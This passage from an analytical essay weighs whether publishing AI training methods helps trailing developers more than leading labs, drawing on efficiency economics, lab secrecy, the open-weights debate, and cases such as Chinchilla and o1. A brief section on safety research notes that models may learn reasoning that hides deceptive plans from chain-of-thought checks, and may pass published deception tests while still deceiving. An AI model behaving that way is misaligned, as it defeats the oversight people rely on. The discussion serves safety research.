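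Harm through a leader's reaction is also hard to establish. If a leader would have spent its extra time on the next product, losing that time does not reduce its safety work. Altman promised earlier releases after DeepSeek's R1, for example, but that is not evidence that OpenAI dropped any safety work. A follower could do harm directly by building something dangerous, but only if it reached a dangerous level of capability sooner because of the paper and then took less care than the leaders who got there first.

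## The view that leaders gain at least as much

The case against publishing depends on followers gaining more than leaders, and some researchers doubt that they do. A better training method helps anyone who trains models, and the leaders train the largest ones. Leaders also have more people to read published research and more compute to test it.

### A better method helps every budget

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from a simple formula:

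p = f(i)

A developer that spends i on training compute gets a model with performance p = f(i). The function f combines two steps: the developer buys calculations, and those calculations produce performance. Cheaper chips improve the first step, and better methods improve the second. Either improvement gives the developer a better model for any given budget.

When training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. There is also a performance effect: a given budget achieves more, which benefits the developers with the largest budgets too. The access effect is easier to notice. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later a company called Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. But by 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4, a more capable model on which it had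 reportedly spent up to $100 million.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), illustrated the curve with invented numbers. A model that cost $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Suppose three developers have those budgets, and published methods make training 2, 100 or 1,000 times as efficient:

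| Training budget | Score now | 2 times as efficient | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | 26% | 60% | 80% |
| $10 million | 40% | 46% | 80% | 100% |
| $100 million | 60% | 66% | 100% | 100% |

Doubling efficiency raises every developer's score by six points, so the richest developer stays 20 points ahead of the second. If a new capability requires a score of 65%, only the richest developer reaches it. The second developer needs a tenfold improvement to reach the richest developer's old score of 60%, and by then the richest developer is at 80%.

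The last two columns show an exception that Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. Once the leader solves every task, further improvements help only other developers. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, for example, so a richer developer can no longer do much better than a poor one. A leader may still keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, especially if it has built its model into products they already use.

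The equal gains in the table depend on every developer having equal access to the improvements. Pilz and colleagues also assume at first that budgets stay constant and that developers can use only models they trained themselves. Dropping the assumption of constant budgets favours the leaders. Amodei argues that companies put the savings from better methods into smarter models, and typically spend more on training than before. If the $100 million developer doubled its budget after the twofold improvement, it would gain 12 points while the others gained six.

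### Doing research in order to use it

Two developers can read the same paper and get different amounts out of it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) call a firm's ability to recognise, understand and apply useful outside knowledge its "absorptive capacity". This ability depends mostly on what the firm's staff already know, and they learn much of that by doing research. A firm's own research therefore also makes other people's results easier to use.

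Suppose a paper reports a method that cuts training compute by a sixth. A company that wants to use it has to judge whether the saving would hold in a much larger model, run experiments to check, and fit the method into its existing training software. A leader can do this for more papers at once than a follower can. Cohen and Levinthal add that keeping up with a fast-moving field requires a larger staff. A firm that stops investing in such a field may never return, because it no longer recognises the developments that would justify returning.

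They tested whether firms do research partly to learn from others, using data on research spending from 1975 to 1977 in 1,719 business units of American manufacturers. If firms do, they should spend more on research where outside knowledge is hard to absorb. Research managers rated how relevant different sciences were to their industries. Spending relative to sales rose more with the relevance of basic sciences, whose findings firms have to adapt heavily, than with that of applied sciences. Computer science, though applied, looked more like a basic science, perhaps because it was advancing so quickly. The results support the idea that firms do research partly to learn, but they don't measure how much any firm gained from a particular publication.

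Cohen and Levinthal (1989) argued in *Innovation and Learning* that leaks between competitors can encourage research, because the more rivals reveal, the more a firm gains from employing people who can understand their work.

This complicates the usual expectation that those furthest behind have the most to copy. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (2015), discuss a model of economic growth in which a country gains from its own innovations and from imitation:

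gain from imitation = m × (level of the frontier − country's own level)

If the frontier is at 100 and m, the share of the gap that a country closes, is 30%, a country at 50 gains 15 points and a country at 25 gains 22.5. But m depends on research effort and skilled workers. If the country at 25 has so little of both that its m is only 10%, it gains 7.5 points, half as much as the country at 50. In Gan's model of AI companies, by contrast, diffusion closes the same share of the gap however far behind the follower is.

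In AI, the argument separates leaders from small firms and most universities more clearly than from fast followers. DeepSeek and Moonshot employ people who invent training methods, so they can presumably use methods that others publish. Cohen and Levinthal also accept that a firm's own research gives it no advantage in absorbing knowledge that anyone can use without expertise. Well-documented code can be nearly that easy to use.

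A large research staff can even make it harder for a leader to use published research. Cohen and Levinthal warn that people who share a specialised internal language may ignore outside ideas. Epoch AI adds that leaders may keep to proven methods while poorer developers risk trying new ones, because a failed training run costs leaders far more.

### Ideas that move from followers to leaders

In its April 2026 article, Epoch AI argues that leaders and followers copy each other, because leaders can read useful papers and also hire the researchers who wrote them. Some researchers leave OpenAI for companies such as Mistral, but others leave universities for the leaders, which have far more compute than universities. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for price differences.

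Copying also takes followers time. Even if a follower understood a leader's method on the day of release, it might need three months to train a new model using that method, while the leader kept improving. Leaders may copy faster than followers. Epoch AI's author heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's o1-style reasoning within about two weeks of its announcement. The author concludes that copying probably doesn't help poorer developers much more than richer ones, but calls the evidence limited.

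Followers have published several methods that leaders might want. One is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention. As a language model generates text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. This key-value cache takes up a lot of memory in long conversations. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains how DeepSeek compresses the keys and values from all of a layer's attention heads, the units that draw information from earlier text, into one shorter list and stores only that. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model performs about as well as it would with standard attention. The method saves memory while the model is running, so a company with more users can save more.

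Amodei called DeepSeek's work on the key-value cache particularly innovative. He expected American companies to soon apply any of DeepSeek's efficiency improvements that they hadn't already discovered. But in the same essay he wrote that American companies would match DeepSeek's low costs through their own progress. He was arguing for export controls on chips and had reason to play down DeepSeek's importance. He also didn't say whether Anthropic had learned anything from DeepSeek's work.

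There is better evidence about OpenAI's gpt-oss models, because the company released their weights. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) appeared about eight months after the DeepSeek-V3 report, and the models it describes use grouped-query attention, an earlier way to shrink the cache, instead of latent attention. Their 64 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values, which cuts the cache to an eighth of its full size.

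OpenAI used other outside work in these models. It credits FlashAttention, a method from academic researchers that reduces memory use, and YaRN, which lets a model handle longer texts. It also compares one small change to an idea in a 2023 blog post. So leaders do pick up published ideas, but gpt-oss can't show whether OpenAI's closed models use DeepSeek's.

The same uncertainty surrounds Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older reinforcement learning method, PPO, trains an extra model called a critic to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the critic, which saves a good deal of compute. Instead, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the training procedure compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the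 average is 0.25. Correct answers are then 0.75 above the average and wrong ones 0.25 below, so training makes correct answers more likely. Pan found that OpenAI's model card doesn't name the reinforcement learning methods behind gpt-oss, so it can't show whether the company uses GRPO.

Muon is an optimizer, a procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) traces it to an open challenge to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. The usual optimizer, Adam, treats the parameters as one long list, while Muon works with the grids of numbers the model uses, which lets it make larger changes at each step.

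Moonshot showed that Muon could work at scale. *MuonAll* (2025) describes how Moonshot added weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and adjusted the size of the updates. Moonshot then trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens and released it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek as developers that adopted Muon for large models. All three are Chinese open-weight developers, so most of the adoption that outsiders can see has been by followers.

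OpenAI has at least hired some of the expertise behind Muon, as Keller Jordan, one of its creators, now works there. The Simons Foundation reports that Microsoft Research uses Polar Express, an improved version of Muon's central calculation. One of Polar Express's inventors says that unnamed "frontier-scale" models use it too. None of this establishes that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains its best models with Muon.

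If a leader did lack Muon, the gain would depend on which estimate of its efficiency is right. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that Moonshot's researchers found Muon about twice as efficient as Adam, which would be worth roughly two and a half to three and a half months to a leader whose effective compute grows ten- to thirtyfold a year. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needs only 10–15% fewer tokens, which would be worth less than a month.

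*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the Muon optimizer with the standard variant of Adam in small experiments. Muon always did better when both used the same amount of data. When both had the same training time, the Adam variant did better on language models, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half the time. NVIDIA has since described ways to spread such calculations efficiently across thousands of chips, which mainly helps developers with that many chips.

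### Does the argument fit the gap?

Followers may stay behind because they have access to the same methods as leaders but less compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by however long its effective compute takes to grow tenfold. If effective compute grows ten- to thirtyfold a year, that takes about 8 to 12 months, which is within the range of 4 to 14 months by which Chinese models have trailed on Epoch AI's index.

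The three-month gap in December 2026 is harder to explain this way, because it corresponds to only about a twofold difference in effective compute. Perhaps the difference in compute has narrowed, or the tests overstate the followers' abilities. Otherwise, followers are getting help that the leaders aren't, for example by training on the leaders' outputs.

Equal access is also the weakest assumption in the argument. Suppose the $100 million developer in the table already uses the twofold improvement to reach its score of 60%. Publication then raises the other two developers' scores by six points but leaves the leader's unchanged, so its lead over the second developer falls from 20 points to 14. Pilz and colleagues recognise that access is often unequal. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues treat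 such secrecy as a reason for the leaders' advantage to grow, but leaders can lose an advantage based on secrecy if someone else publishes the same methods.

The invented example from earlier gave the leader an 80% chance of already having a technique and the follower a 10% chance. The twofold improvement therefore brings an expected 1.2 points to the leader, which spends $100 million, and 5.4 points to the follower, which spends $10 million. If the method is new to them, halving the cost of reaching their current scores saves the leader $50 million and the follower $5 million. Multiplied by the chance that the method is new, the expected savings are $10 million for the leader and $4.5 million for the follower. Leaders can therefore gain more money from a paper while followers gain more capability. Capability matters more for the size of the gap, especially if Amodei is right that companies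 spend the savings on better models.

The argument is strongest for methods developed outside the leading companies. If there was only a 10% chance that a leader already had latent attention when DeepSeek published it, that leader could expect to gain as much capability from the paper as another follower would. DeepSeek already had the method, so publishing it could only help the leaders pull further ahead of DeepSeek.

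## The view that publication changes little or does good

Some people doubt that publication makes much difference to either leaders or followers, because they expect companies to discover or pick up most results within months anyway. Others accept that followers gain but welcome it, because more people can then study advanced AI and it becomes harder for a few companies to control it.

These two positions can both be right about the same paper only if some readers would have waited much longer than others for the result. If everyone would soon have had it anyway, publishing it does little harm but also little good. If a method takes two months to put into use, then by the earlier formula a follower that would have found it in three months gains one month, while a university group that would have waited two years gains 22 months.

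### Few lasting secrets

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and his co-author Anders argue in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that AI companies don't have "that much secret sauce". Shlegeris guessed that he would learn about as much by joining one as by seeing 2.5 months into the future.

Shlegeris's main evidence is that open-weight models aren't far behind the leading ones, even though open-weight developers have less compute and worse data. He would expect a wider gap if the leaders had many important secret methods. Information also leaks, and he often hears gossip about one company from friends at another. Competition pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them, which lets outsiders study them. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and Shlegeris doubts that it could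 wait that long now.

Shlegeris does list some important secrets. One was the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew them before DeepMind published them, which fits the idea that leading companies find the same things at about the same time. Another was the reinforcement learning behind o1, which OpenAI had by November 2023 and kept secret for ten months. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors knew about it. If so, even a leading company can misjudge what its rivals have, and an academic deciding whether to publish knows much less about what these companies have.

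Shlegeris wanted to know what information would help him make AI safer. He gives little weight to secrets about network design, partly because they rarely matter for that. A competitor trying to cut training costs would value them more. He also notes that open-weight developers probably trained their models partly on the outputs of stronger ones. The gap in methods may therefore be larger than the small gap between models suggests, which weakens his main evidence.

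Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, made a similar argument in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said that keeping a disruptive technology closed gives a company only a temporary advantage, and that technology has no secrets, "but replication requires time and cost". He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the world's best to get the same results. He attributed half of this gap to model design and training, and half to less efficient use of data. If effective compute grows ten- to thirtyfold a year, a fourfold gap equals about five to seven months of progress.

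Followers can also learn from a finished product. *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a translated summary of a private meeting in January 2025, where Chinese researchers and investors discussed the company. Participants said that followers needed about a tenth as much compute as leaders, because they could aim for proven results and skip the exploration. Learning from a product works best for abilities that users can see, such as o1's reasoning, and less well for internal advances such as a cheaper way to pretrain a model.

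Even if followers would eventually find a result themselves, publication can save them months. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI released o1. If OpenAI had published the method in November 2023 and DeepSeek had again needed four months, DeepSeek would have had a reasoning model in March 2024, ten months before R1. The real gain would probably have been smaller, because DeepSeek didn't finish V3, the base model for R1, until December 2024.

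Short delays also matter if they apply to every technique. A follower that gets each one three months early is always three months further along in its methods than it would otherwise be. That is a large benefit when the best open-weight model trails the leaders by only about three months.

Shlegeris expects secrecy to increase if AI starts to speed up research dramatically. A company whose own models put it well ahead would have less reason to release them quickly, and staff might gossip less. Followers would then take longer to learn a result that wasn't published, so publishing it would make more difference.

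### Why followers' gains may be worth having

In 2022, the makers of two large open models, OPT and BLOOM, released them partly so that outsiders could study them. Meta's researchers explained that models like OPT were too expensive for most people to reproduce, and hard to study through services that kept the weights private. A university with a model's weights can, for example, switch off part of the network and see how the model's behaviour changes, which it can't do through a chat window. Meta's researchers also published a log of their training problems. Hundreds of researchers collaborated on BLOOM to spread a technology that wealthy organisations mostly kept to themselves.

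Liang gave different reasons for openness. He said DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing papers, and researchers enjoy seeing others build on their work. He thought the company's lasting advantage was a team that could keep innovating. He also wanted China to contribute to technology after decades of "freeriding" on Western work. According to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026), Liang told investors in May 2026 that open-source research would come before commercial products.

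Openness does cost DeepSeek some sales. The company earns money when customers use the copies of its models that it runs itself, but ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* explains that DeepSeek has released every model since R1 under a licence that lets businesses run it on their own machines without paying.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own company, emphasises that companies that use open research can also contribute to it. In a post about R1 quoted in IBTimes UK's *'The Power of Open Source'*, he pointed out that DeepSeek had used Meta's open software and models, then published new ideas that everyone could benefit from.

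LeCun's broader argument is about power. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he predicted that people would get nearly all their information through AI assistants. If a handful of companies controlled those assistants, he said, they would endanger democracy and cultural diversity. He wants many different assistants for the same reason people want many newspapers. The AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched Project Tapestry to build a shared open model, and LeCun now advises the project. Partners would train the model together by exchanging parameters, without handing over their data.

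Releasing weights spreads power more effectively than publishing a training method, because a country that can't afford to train a large model can still adapt an open one to its own languages. This argument therefore supports the release of BLOOM more strongly than the publication of the university researcher's paper.

LeCun also thinks people greatly exaggerate the danger of giving everyone access, and compares restrictions to limiting the printing press in the 15th century. He told the UN audience that language models are smart only in coding and mathematics. But attackers can use a model's coding ability to break into computer systems.

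Large companies made a similar case in July 2026, a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and some American officials began to consider a crackdown on Chinese AI. In an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), they urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories. The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and let many more people look for flaws and develop safeguards. They accepted that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified copies are hard to trace.

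Many signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome. Shepard's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) notes that wider use of open models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips. OpenAI and Google also signed, though they sell access to closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Anthropic was the only frontier company to decline.

Amodei replied in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they increase access and competition. But he doubted that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He worried, for example, that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. He wanted developers to test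 all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. His example is a serious objection to releasing a model that could help with such an attack, but it doesn't apply to most models that universities use for research.

Publication also lets outsiders check results. For example, different teams could reach conflicting estimates of Muon's efficiency because the method was public. If a company keeps a method private, only its own staff can discover that they have overestimated it.

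### Safety research kept inside companies

The few-secrets argument is weakest for safety research. Shlegeris thinks company staff know much more than outsiders about how to train current models to behave well, what goes wrong and how to fix it. He considers this the most important information that outsiders lack. For example, the leading companies have revealed very little about how they do character training, which shapes a model's values and manner.

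This leaves outsiders guessing about risks. Safety researchers often check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs that it plans to deceive someone. But when a company rewards a model for answers that look good, the model may also learn to write reasoning that looks good, and researchers could then miss those signs. Shlegeris wants to know how strongly this affects the leading models, but he can't find out without more details of their training.

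Other developers also lose when safety research is kept private. A company that doesn't know about a safety method has to repeat the research or release its models without the method. Repeating the research takes researchers and compute away from unsolved problems. If the most careful company keeps its methods private as a selling point, its own models may be safer, but other companies' models are less safe than they could be.

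Trailing developers might not use the methods even if they could read about them. According to ChinaTalk, leaked minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors contain no discussion of the dangers of artificial general intelligence, the very capable AI that DeepSeek hopes to build. Founders may not raise such dangers when asking for money, so the omission is weak evidence about how DeepSeek trains its models.

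A developer trying to catch up will most readily adopt safety methods that also improve its product, as RLHF did, and those are the methods most likely to help it catch up. A method that only makes a model safer doesn't have this effect, but a company may ignore it unless customers or governments demand it.

Publishing a safety test can also make it less useful. A company that knows exactly how others check for deception can train its model to pass, while the model still deceives people in ways the test doesn't cover. This is a reason to keep some tests private even if they reveal nothing about capabilities.

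### Comparing alignment with capabilities

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan suggest deciding whether to publish a piece of work by comparing how easily it advances alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, with how much it could advance capabilities. They would widely publish work with little potential to advance capabilities, and at first show riskier work only to a few trusted people and organisations.

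"Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?" generally favours publishing this work, which tries to explain what calculations the parts of a network perform, because alignment probably needs many people to build on one another's work, and new researchers can't read documents that circulate only among insiders. But a better understanding of networks could directly suggest a better design, inspire someone else to look for one, or help engineers test changes faster.

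This had already happened on a small scale. Anthropic's researchers studied induction heads, parts of a network that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text. Two later papers on improving capabilities cited that research as a main motivation, and their authors confirmed this to Hobbhahn and Chan. In a later comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, which examines one such paper, a reader said they knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had reached the best models. The reader still didn't favour publishing everything, because one lasting advance could have a very large effect.

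Hobbhahn and Chan think the risk of publishing depends on the kind of work. Another example of a known mechanism carries very little risk. Methods for detecting what a model represents internally also seem fairly safe, but a basic insight into how networks work could change how everyone designs them. For risky work, they suggest considering who needs to see it. Most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community, so a private document or a post on a specialist forum may achieve much of that benefit without reaching the wider audience of a major conference. They recommend caution because nobody can take an idea back once it is online.

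The comparison between a paper's effects on alignment and on capabilities is hard to use if the two rise together, and Hobbhahn and Chan think they probably do. Suppose a minor paper is worth 2 points to alignment and 1 to capabilities, and a major one is worth 200 and 100. The ratio is the same, but a mistake about the major paper matters a hundred times as much. A researcher who has safely published five minor papers has learned little about whether to publish a major one.

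The researchers they consulted disagreed about how much this matters. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, thought most research that would do harm if published wasn't worth doing. He cared more about which projects people choose, and thought newcomers worried far too much about publication. Another contributor, Lucius, expected that aligning AI would require researchers to understand a language model well enough to write one by hand. He thought such knowledge could greatly increase capabilities, and wanted researchers to agree in advance on rules for sharing it privately.

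Hobbhahn and Chan compare a paper's total effects on alignment and capabilities without estimating them separately for each reader. If the leaders already have an interpretability result that outside researchers lack, a researcher deciding whether to publish it mainly needs to weigh the benefit to outside safety work against what followers could gain.

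## Did leading labs already have the techniques others published?

The invented example assumed an 80% chance that a leader already had a published technique, which made its expected gain 0.6 months. At 20%, the gain would be 2.4 months. A real estimate needs evidence of what companies knew and when, and for a few techniques there are enough records to look for it.

### Dating what a company knew

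The most direct evidence that a lab already had a technique is a dated internal record, such as a message, a code change or the log of a training run, but outsiders rarely see one. In July 2024 TechCentral's *OpenAI's next model may be capable of reasoning* described an OpenAI project called Strawberry, relying on internal documentation and a person familiar with the matter. Staff are more likely to leak projects that excite or alarm them, so journalists seldom hear about a better way to schedule a training run. A leak can also reveal that a method exists without revealing what it is. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* reported that OpenAI engineers had told colleagues about new optimizations that more than halved the cost of running existing models. An academic who had just found a similar saving couldn't tell from this report whether OpenAI had used the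 same method.

Companies also release records themselves, but they choose which ones. They have little reason to search their files for proof that they lacked something.

Lab staff sometimes describe their work later. Hunter Lightman, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning model o1, told the investment firm Sequoia Capital about an "aha moment" when the model's outputs began to approach problems differently. Memories like this are hard to date, and people easily remember an early hunch as the finished method. Employees may also want to believe their company was first, and confidentiality agreements keep many of them quiet.

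Patents carry reliable dates. Google's patent on the transformer claims priority from an application filed on 23 May 2017, about three weeks before the paper appeared. But a company that patents a training method has to disclose it, and can't easily tell whether a rival is using it in private. Many companies will prefer secrecy, so the absence of a patent is very weak evidence that a company lacked a method. The American patent office also normally keeps applications confidential for 18 months.

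Lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents and sworn testimony they would never volunteer. But lawsuits cover only what people sue over, such as copyright, contracts and departing employees, and judges often let companies redact trade secrets. Training methods are among the details most likely to be redacted.

Released models give only partial evidence of a company's methods. Downloadable weights reveal a network's design, as they did for OpenAI's gpt-oss, but much less about how the company trained it. Users of a closed model can only study its answers and how long it takes to produce them. A release also shows only that the company had a method by that date, not when it first had it. Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months in internal use before release. When they wrote, OpenAI had a model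 that performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad and was months from release.

One early record can prove that a company had a technique, but proving that it didn't would require searching all of its records, so the known cases may overstate how often leaders were first. Secrecy has the opposite effect because it hides techniques that companies had but never mentioned, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

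### The Chinchilla scaling laws

In March 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI research company, published a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text. The two compete because:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In 2020, OpenAI published a rule implying that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind later trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and text should grow at the same rate, about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. It tested this rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla beat DeepMind's own Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and had used about the same compute.

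OpenAI's GPT-3 shows how much the rule changed. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, OpenAI could have used the same compute to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The smaller model would have been cheaper to run.

Shlegeris reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew these laws, but gives no names or dates and doesn't say whether either company was already training its models this way.

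The report is plausible, given where the 2020 error came from. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's rule and traced the disagreement to three choices: how the analysis counted the compute used by the network's last layer, how long each run spent warming up, and whether the researchers tuned the optimizer separately for each model size. A company that kept running such experiments could well have noticed the problem. Several of the 2020 paper's authors had since helped found Anthropic, so both companies employed people who knew the original work well.

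In December 2021, Anthropic described a 52-billion-parameter model trained on about 400 billion tokens, or nearly eight tokens per parameter. That ratio is far higher than GPT-3's and far lower than Chinchilla's. Anthropic may have worked out part of the Chinchilla result by then, or it may just have had more text available.

A lab could have known that GPT-3 was trained on too little text without knowing the best ratio of text to model size. DeepMind's own figures weren't final. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to replicate one of its estimates and found problems with it, though their corrected version agreed with the DeepMind paper's other approaches. A leading lab with only the general idea would still have gained something from reading the results of 400 experiments it no longer had to run.

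Meta, by contrast, seems not to have known the rule. Its OPT model, released in May 2022, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 180 billion tokens, about one per parameter. Nine months later it released LLaMA, whose largest version had 65 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Meta's researchers cited DeepMind's work. If Shlegeris is right about OpenAI and Anthropic, DeepMind's paper helped Meta, which was behind them, more than it helped either of them.

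### Reinforcement learning on written reasoning

The best-documented secret is the method behind o1: reinforcement learning that rewards the model when its written reasoning leads to a correct answer.

TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* dates OpenAI's breakthrough to 2023, when researchers combined language models with reinforcement learning and gave the model extra computation while it worked on a question. None of these was new, but the combination made the model much better at unfamiliar maths problems. The company first called the project Q*, and later Strawberry.

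In November 2023, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) described a letter in which staff researchers warned the board about a powerful discovery. Fortune (2023) added that OpenAI, after Reuters contacted it, acknowledged a project called Q* in an internal email, and that the system could reportedly pass basic maths tests. Both articles were written before o1 existed, so they can't reflect hindsight about it. They show that the project existed, but not that OpenAI had the finished method. OpenAI later set up a team to develop the work further, and had to divert staff and chips to o1.

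In February 2024 DeepSeek published GRPO, a less compute-intensive form of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* reported that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it beat open models of up to 70 billion parameters at maths. OpenAI was by then using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, so it already had the broad idea. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it also had GRPO's shortcut of comparing each answer's score with the average for its group.

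OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024, and Metz (2024) identified it as the model that staff called Strawberry. The company hid most of the model's reasoning from users and revealed little about its training. But team members said they had used reinforcement learning to improve its chain of thought (*Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*), so competitors learned which direction had worked.

RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* dates both DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 to 20 January 2025. On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, k1.5 scored 77.5 to o1's 74.4. DeepSeek also released R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating worked examples. Apparently a skilled follower could reach similar results within about four months once it knew that the approach worked. However, both companies could also study o1's answers,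 and OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, and that other laboratories' replications suggest its method didn't need them.

Mark Chen, a leader of OpenAI's o1 project, wrote about a week after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. This is better evidence than most staff statements because it credited a rival that had just alarmed OpenAI's investors, though it also implied that OpenAI had been first. "Independently" slightly overstates the case. DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm came before o1, but DeepSeek finished R1 after OpenAI's staff had said publicly that reinforcement learning worked.

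Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other leading labs knew about the method. If so, OpenAI would have learned nothing from a paper explaining it in early 2024, but the paper could have saved Google and Anthropic months.

Release dates don't show when Google and Anthropic caught up with OpenAI's o1. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic released its first in February 2025, five weeks after R1, but it had reproduced o1-style reasoning within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, according to a second-hand account that Epoch AI's author heard. If that account is right, Anthropic did not learn the method from DeepSeek.

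When DeepSeek published R1's method, OpenAI certainly had something equivalent, Google very probably did, and Anthropic probably did, but many other people didn't. A Nature article reprinted in Scientific American quotes Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, as saying that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

### Published work that leaders lacked

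The clearest counterexample is the transformer, which OpenAI adopted from a Google paper. In April 2017 OpenAI was still publishing work on language models built from LSTMs, an older network design. Google's paper came out that June, and a year later OpenAI released the first GPT model, which used a transformer. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, recalled in a 2023 interview that the transformer's advantages were clear to the company the day after the paper appeared. His recollection fits the work published before and after the paper, and OpenAI had no motive to credit Google falsely.

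When Google published the transformer in 2017, it was far ahead of OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, in staff and compute. The transformer helped OpenAI overtake Google, which shows that today's leaders have learned a great deal from publications.

A paper may even have contributed to o1. R&D World notes that press descriptions of Strawberry resemble STaR, a method academics published in 2022. STaR starts with a few worked examples and has a model write reasoning for many more questions. It then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats. If OpenAI built on STaR, the method it kept secret for ten months grew out of other researchers' published work. The resemblance is suggestive, but several groups were trying similar things.

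Two methods from Stanford are harder to judge. One, FlashAttention, appeared in May 2022. A transformer compares each token with the others, and the usual software stored the resulting table in the chip's main memory, which is slow to read and write. FlashAttention computes the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fastest memory and never stores the whole table, so it gets the same answer faster.

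OpenAI credited FlashAttention in its gpt-oss documentation in August 2025, more than three years after the paper was published, so the credit doesn't show whether OpenAI's engineers already had something similar in 2022. Two Google researchers had described a related way to save memory in December 2021, so Google, at least, already had part of the idea.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) followed in May 2023. It skips the separate reward model used in RLHF and adjusts the language model directly, making the answers people preferred more likely relative to the ones they rejected. The blogger morluto lists DPO among the techniques Moonshot used to shorten k1.5's answers. There is less evidence about whether leading labs used it. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune its models with DPO, under its published name, since December 2024, so the company evidently read the paper and wrote working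 code. However, it could still have trained its own models another way.

There is good evidence that a leading lab adopted the published version of each Stanford method, but no good evidence about what the lab already had before publication.

### Two companies, one hypothesis

A case from October 2026 has unusually precise dates. It concerns 3-SAT, a problem in logic. The task is to find out whether any combination of values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of n true-or-false variables. Trying every combination can take 2ⁿ steps, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the time needed by any method must grow exponentially with n.

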